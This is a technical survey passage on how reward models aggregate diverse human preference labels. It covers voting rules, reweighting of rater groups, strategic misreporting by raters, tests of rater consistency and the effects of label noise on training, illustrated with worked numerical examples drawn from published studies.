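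If a developer merges votes into majority verdicts before training, the fitted scores instead rank answers by how many contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. A comes first because it wins both of its contests. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses a jury of personalised reward models that vote openly on candidate answers, and compares Borda count with Copeland, plurality and instant-runoff voting. Of these rules, only Borda count would choose B from the three answers here.

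Each of these rules has some defect. Under Borda count, B would lose to A if the developer removed C from the options, although nobody had changed their mind about A or B. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) sets out the classic result about this condition, which Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. With three or more options, the only rules that accept every possible set of rankings, always return a complete and consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences and satisfy independence are those that simply follow one person. No choice of group weights can therefore meet all four conditions without giving one person all the weight.

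### Correcting a narrow pool to population shares

The 55% and 45% might describe only the people who happened to take the job. If the developer wants the model to reflect a larger population, it can weight each label by its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the labels. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification.

Suppose a group makes up 30% of the population but supplies only 50 of 1,000 labels. Each of its labels gets a weight of 0.30/0.05, or 6, and every other label gets 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. If 80% of the group and 40% of everyone else prefer A to B, A's support is 42% in the unweighted labels and 52% after weighting, which matches its support in the population and makes A the majority choice.

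The cost is precision. The effective sample size is

1,000² / (50 × 6² + 950 × 0.74²) ≈ 432.

The typical error in an evenly divided vote rises from 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points, a reasonable trade-off for removing a 10-point bias. But nearly four fifths of the remaining variance comes from those 50 labels, and the calculation treats them as independent. If two people supplied 25 each, and any two labels from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the group's 50 labels would provide only as much information as about 6 independent ones. The effective size of the whole dataset would then be about 65.

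Survey researchers sometimes cap large weights to limit this loss. A cap of 3 would raise the effective sample size from 432 to about 826 if the labels are independent. It would also lower the estimate to 46%, so the less popular answer would win again.

Reweighting fails if the few members of the group who took part are not typical of it. For example, the group might be mostly rural and religious, while the members who found an online rating job might be young graduates in a city. If only half of these graduates prefer A, the weighted estimate is 43%, while the true figure is 52%. A weight of 6 makes them represent 30% of the population, but it doesn't correct for how their preferences differ from those of members who never signed up. The problem can't be detected from the labels or from the effective sample size, which is still 432.

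Dividing the group further, say by education, helps only if each part includes some raters. It also leaves fewer labels in each part, which requires larger weights. Recruiting 300 of the 1,000 raters from the group would avoid the loss of precision, but the developer would still need to include members who are harder to reach.

Even perfect population weights don't determine how to combine the groups' views. If 55% and 45% were the true population shares, fitting one score would still choose B and majority voting would still choose A.

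### Axioms that preference learning violates

Social choice theorists often judge a rule by axioms, conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to preference learning:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking, provided the reward model can express it.

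Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality but fails majority consistency, since the majority's ranking of the three answers is A, B, C and Borda count puts B first. A real reward model can't set each answer's score independently, because it has to calculate scores from features of the answers in order to judge new ones. It can then fail Pareto optimality too.

Ge and colleagues prove this for linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a learned coefficient and add the results. Their theorem covers a broad family of convex losses, including the standard one. For any such loss, there are answers and raters for which the best-fitting model violates both axioms, even if the developer knows every rater's complete ranking.

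A reward model can give an answer a lower score than another even when every rater prefers it, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model scores answers on only two features, detail and warmth. Three answers have detail and warmth of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A fourth is a copy of the third with very slightly less detail and half that amount more warmth. Sixty per cent of raters value a unit of warmth three times as much as a unit of detail. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth. Everyone prefers the copy to the original, because the extra warmth outweighs the lost detail for the majority and the minority likes having less detail. But the best-fitting coefficients are about 0.2 for detail and 0.1 for warmth, a mixture of values that neither group holds. With these coefficients, the loss of detail outweighs the gain in warmth, so the copy scores lower than the original.

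The unanimous pair loses because the two answers are so similar that they barely affect the fit. If they differed more, their labels would have more influence and could correct the order. Ge and colleagues' proof also relies on near-copies. The theorem therefore shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended it to richer reward models.

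A loss that counts only majority verdicts restores majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues show that every linear rule based on majority verdicts alone fails Pareto optimality. They offer another rule that satisfies both axioms. From the answers the reward model can rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, it picks the one that beats the most others by majority vote, then fills each later place in the same way. The rule needs the majority's verdict on every pair of answers, but most raters see only a few pairs, so a developer would have to estimate many of the verdicts. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm, also for linear models. On synthetic and real data, it sometimes violated the two axioms, but less often than the standard fit did.

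Majority consistency is also less obviously desirable than Pareto optimality when groups have different values. If 51% of raters agreed on everything, majority consistency would let them decide the order of every pair.

### Near-duplicate answers

A language model often produces the same answer in several wordings, and this changes the Borda count. Suppose the developer adds a second version of A that everyone finds slightly worse than the first. The original A now wins 100% of comparisons with the second version and 55% with each of B and C, an average of 0.70. B wins 45% against each version of A and 100% against C, an average of 0.63, so the added paraphrase has put A ahead of B. If raters were indifferent between versions, it would take nine versions of A to put A ahead.

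Procaccia and colleagues prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that standard reward fitting is sensitive to such near-duplicates, and they propose weighting answers instead of raters. Their method places all possible answers in a space where similar ones are close together, and weights each candidate answer by the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. Nine paraphrases of A would divide roughly the weight that a single A would have had, and B would come first again.

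Under this weighting, adding a close enough copy of an answer provably changes the other answers' scores only slightly, if raters' preferences change smoothly as answers change. Moral judgments may not fit this assumption well, because one word can turn a gentle joke about a priest into an insult. The developer also has to choose how to measure similarity, and a measure that treats the joke and the insult as close would make them share a weight when each should have its own.

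### How much welfare a rule can lose

A rater's label shows which answer she prefers but not how much she cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' labels. Most customers are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, American aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. This spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they may need to afford college.

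The grant information has the higher average utility, where utility is a number for how much an answer is worth to someone, but the lower Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two measures give the same ranking when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. That condition fails here because opinions about the grant information vary far more than opinions about other content. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. They caution against treating this as a reason to favour intense preferences everywhere, since deferring to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

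The three answers about the diagnosis show how much can depend on this missing information. Suppose the 55% value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 45% value B at 1 and A at 0. Average utility is then 0.55 for A and about 0.95 for B. If the 55% instead value B at only 0.1 and the 45% value it at only 0.2, the averages become 0.55 for A and about 0.15 for B. The rankings are the same in both cases, so Borda count still chooses B. That is the best choice in the first case, but it gets only about a quarter of the possible utility in the second.

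*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this kind of loss. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst possible population. The paper assumes that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each rater chooses with some randomness, following the Bradley–Terry formula with a rationality parameter β. At a β of 5, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. Because of this randomness, someone who barely prefers A will often pick B, so the vote shares contain some information about how strongly people feel.

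That information is incomplete, however many raters the developer hires. When each rater compares only one pair, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At a β of 5, the minimum distortion is about 2.5, so in the worst case even the best method gets only 40% of the achievable average. For large β, Borda count's distortion is at least about β, which is twice the minimum, and at most on the order of β².

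A rule called maximal lotteries achieves the minimum distortion by choosing answers at random, with probabilities such that no other way of choosing would beat it in more than half of comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards this target by having it compete against versions of itself. The difference between methods grows when training penalizes moving away from the starting model, because the output then depends on how far apart the scores are as well as their order. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps its bound on distortion under this penalty, while the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the two answers in each pair are not sampled independently.

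These guarantees are for the worst-case population, which may look nothing like a developer's raters. In the diagnosis example, maximal lotteries would always choose A because it beats both of the others, but A is the worse choice when the majority likes B almost as much. The analysis also treats each prompt separately and leaves out errors in generalising between prompts. Finally, it gives everyone the same scale from 0 to 1, which assumes that a developer can compare how strongly different people feel. That assumption is itself a moral judgment about weights.

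### Raters who vote strategically

B's victory gives the majority a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% claim to rank the answers A, C, B, then B wins only 45% of its comparisons with each of the others. Its Borda count falls to 0.45, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.55. Not all of the majority need to misreport, because A comes first once more than 35% of all raters do so, which is just under two thirds of the majority.

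The 45% could respond by claiming to rank C first, since they prefer even C to A. Every label would then favour C over B, and C would win with 0.725, although everyone actually prefers B to C. A developer reading the labels would find no sign of carelessness.

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for raters with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single rater can ruin the result for everyone else by exaggerating her preference on a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

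They also prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one in which raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences, achieves at most 1/k of the best average welfare in the worst case. The proof treats training as an election and applies a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. That rater's favourite may be terrible for everyone else, and the two fixed options may be worthless to everyone.

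Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming, roughly, that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. Their method estimates each rater's coefficients separately and takes the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose three raters want coefficients of 1, 2 and 3. If the third claims to want 100, the average jumps from 2 to about 34, but the median stays at 2. As the number of raters and labels increases, the incentive to lie shrinks and the model's average value to the raters approaches the best possible.

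The median can be far from what a large minority wants. If 55% of raters want a coefficient near 1 and 45% want one near 10, the median is near 1 however strongly the 45% feel. The method also requires rater identifiers and enough varied labels from each person to estimate their preferences. Its benefit depends on whether raters want to influence the model and know how. A contractor who sees a few dozen unrelated pairs has little opportunity to do so, but members of an organised campaign might have plenty.

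Developers can also secure honesty by picking one rater at random and following her preferences, a procedure called random dictatorship. No rater can gain by lying, because her report matters only if she is picked, and then the developer follows it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that when preferences are linear in an answer's features, one model can give everyone the same expected results as the random draw. It also shows that developers can secure honesty by holding a separate vote on each question the deployed model will face and counting only which side each rater takes, so exaggerating has no effect. Under separate majority votes, a majority group wins every question, while random dictatorship gives each group influence in proportion to its size.

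### Average, worst-off and proportional rules

To compare rules for weighting groups, suppose one group makes up 80% of the population, another makes up 20%, and we know each group's utility for three answers. Answer X is worth 1 to the large group and 0 to the small one, and answer Z is worth 0 to the large group and 1 to the small one. Answer Y is a compromise worth 0.85 to the large group and 0.5 to the small one.

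| Rule | What the model answers | Large group gets | Small group gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | X | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Best for the worst-off group, one answer only | Y | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Proportional | X 80% of the time, Z 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for maximising an average. As Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise it, if a society's preferences follow the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and it is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem leaves the weights open, so a developer can't use it to decide how much a group should count. The strongest objection to using population shares as the weights is that, as in the table, the small group gets nothing so that the average can rise by 0.02.

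Maximising the utility of the worst-off group prevents this, but it ignores how much other people lose. If the rule could mix answers, it would choose Y 74% of the time and Z 26%, which gives both groups 0.63. The large group gets 0.22 less than it would if the rule always chose Y, and the small group gets 0.13 more. The mixture would be the same if the small group were 1% of the population. Groups would also have an incentive to exaggerate how badly off they are, and the developer would have to decide what counts as a group. If an algorithm finds the groups, a cluster of careless raters whose labels fit no answer well could end up as the worst-off group and steer the model.

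A proportional rule gives every group some influence and requires knowing only each group's favourite, with no comparison of utilities. It can also preserve the variety of people's views in the model's answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to build it without first assigning raters to groups, which is to fit several reward models whose combined choices match the observed share of raters on each side. The main objection is that random choice can miss a good compromise. In the example, both groups would prefer always getting Y to getting the proportional mixture. Proportionality is also a poor rule for factual questions. If a fifth of raters wrongly believed that a medicine was safe, a fifth of users would be told that it was.

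Wojtowicz and colleagues propose combining the first two rules by maximising the average while limiting how much any person or group may be harmed. If the small group must get at least 0.4, the best mixture is Y 80% of the time and X 20%, which gives the large group 0.88 and the small group exactly 0.4. Protecting the worst-off as far as possible is the special case where the limit is as strict as possible. People who disagreed about the weights would then disagree about where to set the minimum, but a developer can publish that figure and others can dispute it.

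These calculations use utilities that a developer doesn't have. If raters split evenly between two answers, they might all be nearly indifferent, or half might feel strongly on each side. A rule that protects the worst-off should treat these cases differently, but one label per rater can't distinguish them. Halpern and colleagues report that under mild conditions two comparisons per rater are enough, because they show which preferences occur together in the same person.

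## Studies of raters that try to tell error from a different view

The voting rules in social choice theory assume that each label expresses what the rater thinks. A developer who wants to give a minority its fair share of influence therefore needs to know which dissenting labels express a view and which are mistakes. Developers have several tests for this, but each measures something narrower than sincerity or good judgment.

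### What the common tests detect

| Test | What a bad result suggests | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | The rater doesn't know or share the standard behind the fixed answers | Whether the fixed answers are right |
| Attention checks, such as "choose the third option" | She wasn't reading at that moment | Raters who read carefully but misunderstand the task |
| Inter-rater agreement | She judges differently from the others | Why she differs |
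| Repeated items | Her answer is unstable | A mistake she makes every time |
| Reworded items | She reacts to the wording more than to the content | A stable misunderstanding of the question |
| Response time | She answered too fast to have read the item | Slow raters who aren't thinking |

Response time is useful because it doesn't depend on a rater's opinions. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 of them, 15% of the pool, for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They also removed 13 of the 173 raters in India and the United States who had judged a companion dataset of 990 conversations.

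Neither sign involves disagreeing with other raters, so a careful dissenter would usually stay in the pool. But someone who sincerely believed that a chatbot's words can't harm anyone might also label every conversation safe. The design called for equal numbers in three age groups, yet 49 of the remaining 104 raters were in the youngest group. The released data includes the removed raters, so other researchers can check whether recruitment or the filter caused this imbalance.

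Measured agreement between raters depends on the formula as well as on the raters. In DICES, Latine raters agreed most by a standard reliability coefficient, while white raters agreed most by the share of people who chose the most popular label. For example, suppose 90% of one group labels each answer "safe". The most popular label has 90% support, but a coefficient that corrects for chance is 0, because the group's general leaning explains all of its agreement. Another group splits 80 to 20 on every item, favouring "safe" on half of them and "harmful" on the other half. Its most popular label has only 80% support, but its coefficient is 0.36. A developer who weighted groups by internal agreement could favour either one, depending on the formula.

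### Comparing a rater with herself

Repeating or rewording items comes closest to separating error from dissent, because it checks raters only against their own labels. In the earlier statistical example, the sincere minority member would repeat her own labels much more often than the careless rater with the same reliability score.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for this kind of evidence in two public datasets. PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) contains scores that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to chatbot answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. Few preference datasets contain repeat ratings of the same item by the same person, so the researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly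 one standard deviation of the differences within raters.

By this definition, 19.9% of rating pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent. Both figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves.

In PRISM, the chatbot's answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the other 71, the person may have scored the two answers differently because one was better. A robustness check on a much larger set of PRISM pairs found an inconsistency rate of about 55%, which hardly changed when the researchers required the prompts to be more alike. Differences between prompts therefore can't explain most of the inconsistency, but differences between answers might.

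The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of those pairs differed in harmfulness. One pair, for example, consists of a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and a request for a more graphic account of abuse over several days. The detailed results imply that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

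The three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent give a cleaner estimate. For these pairs, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Differences this large were common for two technical requests, one about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems (24%) and one about reverse-engineering an app (22%), but rare for harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5%). One person gave the two reactor prompts scores of 100 and 0. The average score also fell from 80 to 65 between the two wordings, so the wording influenced the group as a whole, not just a few erratic raters.

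### Why people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases into four types:

- A non-attitude (25 cases) is a response from someone who has no real preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
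- A constructed preference (14 cases) is a judgment that someone forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive.
- A measurement artifact (4 cases) comes from confusion or inattention, as when someone gave 47 to an answer that merely repeated the prompt.
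- A genuine but unsettled preference (1 case) concerned a chatbot that agreed with a political statement.

A non-attitude, an answer from a rater who has no real opinion, contains no information about the rater's values, so it deserves no weight. But a rater who chooses A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and the developer could reasonably train on a 75% probability of choosing A.

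The 44 cases are too few and too selective to show how common each type is. The researchers included only ratings that had changed, so the cases don't show how often people repeated their scores. Only four cases involved ethical or political values. The researchers also relied partly on content to classify the cases. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, which helps explain why they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. However, someone who scores each answer relative to the others she has just seen could also give the same greeting different scores.

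### Why a consistency filter changes the moral verdict

To find out what would happen if a developer removed inconsistent raters, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for each rater in PluriHarms. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and the researchers kept only the classifications on which all three agreed. For every rater with at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated

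inconsistency ratio = (variance of her scores within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of her scores of the same size).

A ratio near 1 means that her scores vary as much within the theme as they do across unrelated prompts.

The half of raters with lower ratios scored content 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Raters' ratios correlated with their average harm scores at −0.65. The researchers then simulated panels of five, counting a prompt as harmful if at least three members scored it above 50. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

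The 13.2-point gap is between the two halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The appendix gives the number of changed verdicts, 17, but not the total behind the 18.6%. It also reports 11 changed verdicts when panels came only from the less consistent half. The researchers did not compare these results with those from a random half of the raters, which would show how many verdicts change simply because the panels are small.

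The link between consistency and strictness has at least two possible explanations, and they have opposite implications for weighting.

Random answers pull scores towards the middle of the scale. If a prompt deserves a score of 80 and a careless rater answers at random 30% of the time, her average score for it is 71. This makes her seem more permissive than she is, and removing her ratings would correct the overall score.

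But a careful rater can also have a high ratio. Suppose five prompts about self-injury range from a request for safety advice to a request for instructions. One rater thinks any answer on the subject is dangerous and gives scores of 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100. Another judges each case separately and gives 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100. If random sets of either rater's scores have a variance of 1,000, their ratios are 0.01 and 1.06. The second rater looks no more consistent than chance, although she might give the same scores next week. Removing her raises the average score from 74 to 94, so favoring raters who apply blanket rules gives the developer a stricter model.

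Exact repeats would help to separate these explanations, but PluriHarms has none. If people with high ratios repeated their own scores as reliably as everyone else, the filter would be selecting raters by moral outlook. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not train a reward model, and they say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve one.

A developer couldn't have identified the inconsistent raters from their backgrounds. Among 97 raters, race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures had little or no effect on the ratio. Of the variation that these traits left unexplained, about 51% was between themes and 11% between raters. This supports letting a rater's reliability vary with the topic, as some statistical models do. But some of the variation between themes may reflect how much the prompts within each theme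 differed in severity.

### How much groups differ

Consistency checks don't measure whose views are in the pool. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed the DICES ratings and found that race, gender and age influenced them in combination, and that this influence also depended on how harmful the conversation was. Correcting separately for race and for gender could therefore miss a difference that appears only among, say, older women of one ethnic group. Estimating such differences takes many raters. DICES crossed three age groups with four racial or ethnic groups, and if the 104 remaining raters were spread evenly, each of the twelve combinations would have about nine people. On a conversation that divides raters evenly, the estimate for each combination would have a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

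PRISM covers many more countries than DICES, but its participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues found that people from different backgrounds tended to raise different topics, and that which models seemed best depended on who was sampled. A difference in scores between two countries may therefore reflect what people asked as well as how they judged the answers. To compare moral views directly, a developer would have to show both groups the same items, as DICES did.

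Raters' attitudes can matter as much as their demographic categories. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues asked people about their beliefs and backgrounds and had them rate the toxicity of online posts. Conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Such raters could pass every attention check and give the same labels each time. Some might change their label after learning what a dialect expression means, which would reveal a misunderstanding, but others would keep their labels.

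Group membership usually explains only a small share of the variation in individual labels. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) found that demographic, social and behavioural variables together explained less than about 10% of the variation in existing datasets of subjective judgments. A developer who predicts a rater's answer from her ethnicity or age will therefore often be wrong.

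A difference between groups can decide the verdict even if it explains only a small share of the variance in labels. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 40% of the first and 60% of the second call an answer harmful. The variance of the labels is 0.25, and the difference between the groups accounts for 0.01 of it, or 4%. But the majority verdict is "harmless" if the developer recruits only from the first group and "harmful" if it recruits only from the second.

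The remaining 96% of the variance combines lasting differences between individuals with momentary error, and a developer can separate the two only by having people label the same items more than once. If people in this example gave the same label again 82% of the time, lasting differences within the groups would account for 60% of the total variance and momentary error for 36%. With one label per person, a developer couldn't tell this case from one in which everyone in a group was equally undecided.

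### Experts and crowd workers

One response to unreliable labels is to hire experts. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, review earlier studies of text summarisation in which crowd workers' quality scores did not correlate with those of experts. But the experts' ratings became reliable only after they met and discussed their differences.

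Gooding and Mansoor used summarisation data collected by researchers who agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. After those researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion can correct a misreading or reveal an overlooked fact, but it can also lead a lone dissenter to give in. A developer should therefore record each person's label before and after the discussion.

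Agreement also depends on how different the two answers are in quality. Raters split 11 to 11 on one pair of nearly equivalent summaries about a road trip, while all 22 chose the same summary in another pair. Gooding and Mansoor found that reward models trained on a range of agreement levels were more accurate than those trained only on the comparisons with the highest agreement. Training only on those with the lowest agreement gave the worst results. They studied summaries, so their results don't show how to treat moral disagreement.

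MultiPref, the dataset for which RE-PO and RGPO estimated reliabilities, was designed to compare experts with ordinary crowd workers. Each pair of answers has labels from two people of each kind. A developer can use such data to test whether the two kinds of rater differ only in skill. If each item has one true answer, everyone errs independently, and experts are right 90% of the time and crowd workers 75%, then two experts agree on 82% of items, two crowd workers on 62.5%, and an expert and a crowd worker on 70%. Under these assumptions, agreement between the two kinds always lies between the agreement rates within each kind. If it is lower than both, something other than skill must separate them. They might apply different standards, or one group might share a mistake.

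The same test works for any two groups, including a religious minority and everyone else, though it doesn't show which group is right.

Researchers can also read the disputed items. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into ten categories under four headings: unclear tasks, style, refusals and rater error. They traced most of the disagreements to causes such as unclear tasks and style rather than error. For example, if a user asks for "a short story" without giving a length, one rater may prefer 200 words and another 800 without either making a mistake.

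### How many raters an item needs

Reading disputed items helps only if the developer has enough labels to see how people divide. Suppose dissent on an item could come either from random error in 10% of labels or from a view that 30% of people hold. With five raters, at least two would dissent 8% of the time if the cause were error and 47% of the time if it were the minority view. With 20 raters, at least five would dissent 4% and 76% of the time, respectively. A developer who has five labels and takes at least two dissents as a sign of a minority view will therefore raise few false alarms but miss the view about half the time.

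In a related study, *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology examined how to allocate a fixed number of ratings when comparing two models. They fitted a simulation to the patterns of disagreement in five sets of human ratings. One simulated model reproduced the distribution of human answers, and the other mixed in some noise. They looked for the smallest number of ratings that reliably distinguished the models, varying the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. The table gives their results when the noisier model's answers contained 30% noise.

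| Ratings data | Comparing majority votes: total ratings (raters per item) | Comparing the full spread of answers: total ratings (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES safety ratings | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job-related tweets, whose viewpoint | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job-related tweets, job changes | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

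A developer that cares only about the majority's answer should usually collect one or two labels on each of many items. If it wants a model to reflect how opinion is divided, it needs far more raters per item, though no more ratings in total. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten.

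The larger numbers of raters per item in the table are not practical targets. With 140 raters per item, a thousand ratings cover only seven items, and the number in the last row allows only one. So few items are enough in a simulation where one model is noisier on every item, but seven questions can't represent the moral situations that come up in chatbot use. The narrowest confidence intervals for the full spread of answers also came from ten or fewer raters per item, so the best number depends on the statistic as well as the goal. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected data.

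Other studies differ on how many ratings each item needs. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) suggests that as many as 100 raters per item could make comparisons more sensitive. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), which compared one rating per item with two, favours covering more items when the budget is fixed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that developers need more ratings to get a statistically significant result when the analysis accounts for each rater contributing many labels.

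These studies are all about evaluating models, and none measures how many raters per item are best for training. A developer could reasonably collect one or two labels on most training items and 20 or more on a smaller set of moral questions, where it needs to know how people's views differ.

### Sorting a dissenting label

Repeats, rewording and explanations are more useful together than alone. In the case of the terminal diagnosis, where two of ten raters disagreed with the rest about which answer was more harmful, a developer could investigate each of their labels as follows:

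1. Check how long the rater took and whether she passed nearby attention checks. If she clearly didn't read the item, discard the label and ask again.
2. Show her the same pair in a later session, with the answers in the opposite order. If her choice changes, repeat the item before deciding whether she was careless or has a weak preference.
3. Ask what she took "harmful" to mean and which facts she relied on. Correct any misunderstanding and let her choose again. If she changes her label, treat the original as a misread instruction or a factual mistake.
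4. Show her a reworded version and a similar case, such as a family hiding a debt. If she gives the same answer for the same reason, treat the label as a different value.
5. Show the original pair to more people, including people from other backgrounds, to estimate how many share her view.

The developer should put some of the majority's labels through the same steps. Otherwise it will find mistakes only among dissenters, and raters may learn that a follow-up question means they gave the wrong answer.

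A rater repeating a dissenting label once is weak evidence that she has a settled view. Suppose half of the dissenting labels are coin tosses and half come from people who report a settled view 90% of the time. If a rater repeats her label once, the probability that she has a settled view rises from 50% to 64%, and after three repeats it is 85%. She might also remember her earlier answer and repeat it to look consistent, which is why Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between repeats.

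They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project with 10,000 ratings. But they also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which at their suggested rate of 5–8% would require each rater to judge roughly 190 to 400 items. The average person contributed far fewer to NVIDIA's 2025 dataset, so the procedure suits long-term contractors better than large, diverse crowds. With such crowds, it would have to be limited to a few important items.

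The third step is the least reliable. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or comparisons between groups to find such differences. An interview may still not reveal why a rater chose a label, because people can invent reasons for careless choices, and a contractor could have a chatbot write them. A rater may also change her label to please the developer. On moral questions, people may disagree about the meaning of the instruction itself. If one rater counts a lie to a dying man as a harm and another counts only suffering, the developer can call this a misreading only if its instructions defined harm.

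The procedure also can't distinguish a reasonable minority view from a prejudice. A rater who despises a religious group may pass every step, and the developer would still have to decide on moral grounds how much weight to give her label.

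## Training experiments on what reweighting does to the model

Some researchers have trained models with less weight on labels that look doubtful. Others have given more weight to chosen groups of raters or let the developer set each group's weight. Researchers report improvements over equal weighting with both approaches, but they measured success differently, and a rater who sincerely disagrees with the others can gain influence under one approach and lose it under the other.

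### How much harm random errors do

To measure the harm from wrong labels, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) therefore treated a large reward model's labels as correct. They used it to label pairs of answers written by a much smaller language model, corrupted a chosen share of the labels, and trained the small model on the result with DPO. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the small model's answers after this training beat its answers from before.

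Below a noise rate of 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, and made it worse only when the labels were random.

The pattern arises partly because random errors weaken the training signal. If a share ε of labels is reversed at random, the average signal towards the right answer is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. To get the same precision, a developer then needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%, so a large dataset can make up for 20% noise but not for 45%.

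Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise, including one that put most of the errors on close pairs, and found that they did similar harm. In all three, however, the errors were independent of one another. Suppose 20% of all labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, the right answer still gets 80% of the labels on every topic. If the same number of errors all fall on one topic, because the raters share a bias about it, the model learns that topic backwards and the rest perfectly.

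Their paper is also a source for the common estimate that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy, which Cao and colleagues repeat when arguing for RE-PO. For human raters, the range is 19–37%. But the paper counts a label as noisy if it disagrees with a reference, such as an expert's choice, so the estimate may include sincere differences of opinion as well as mistakes.

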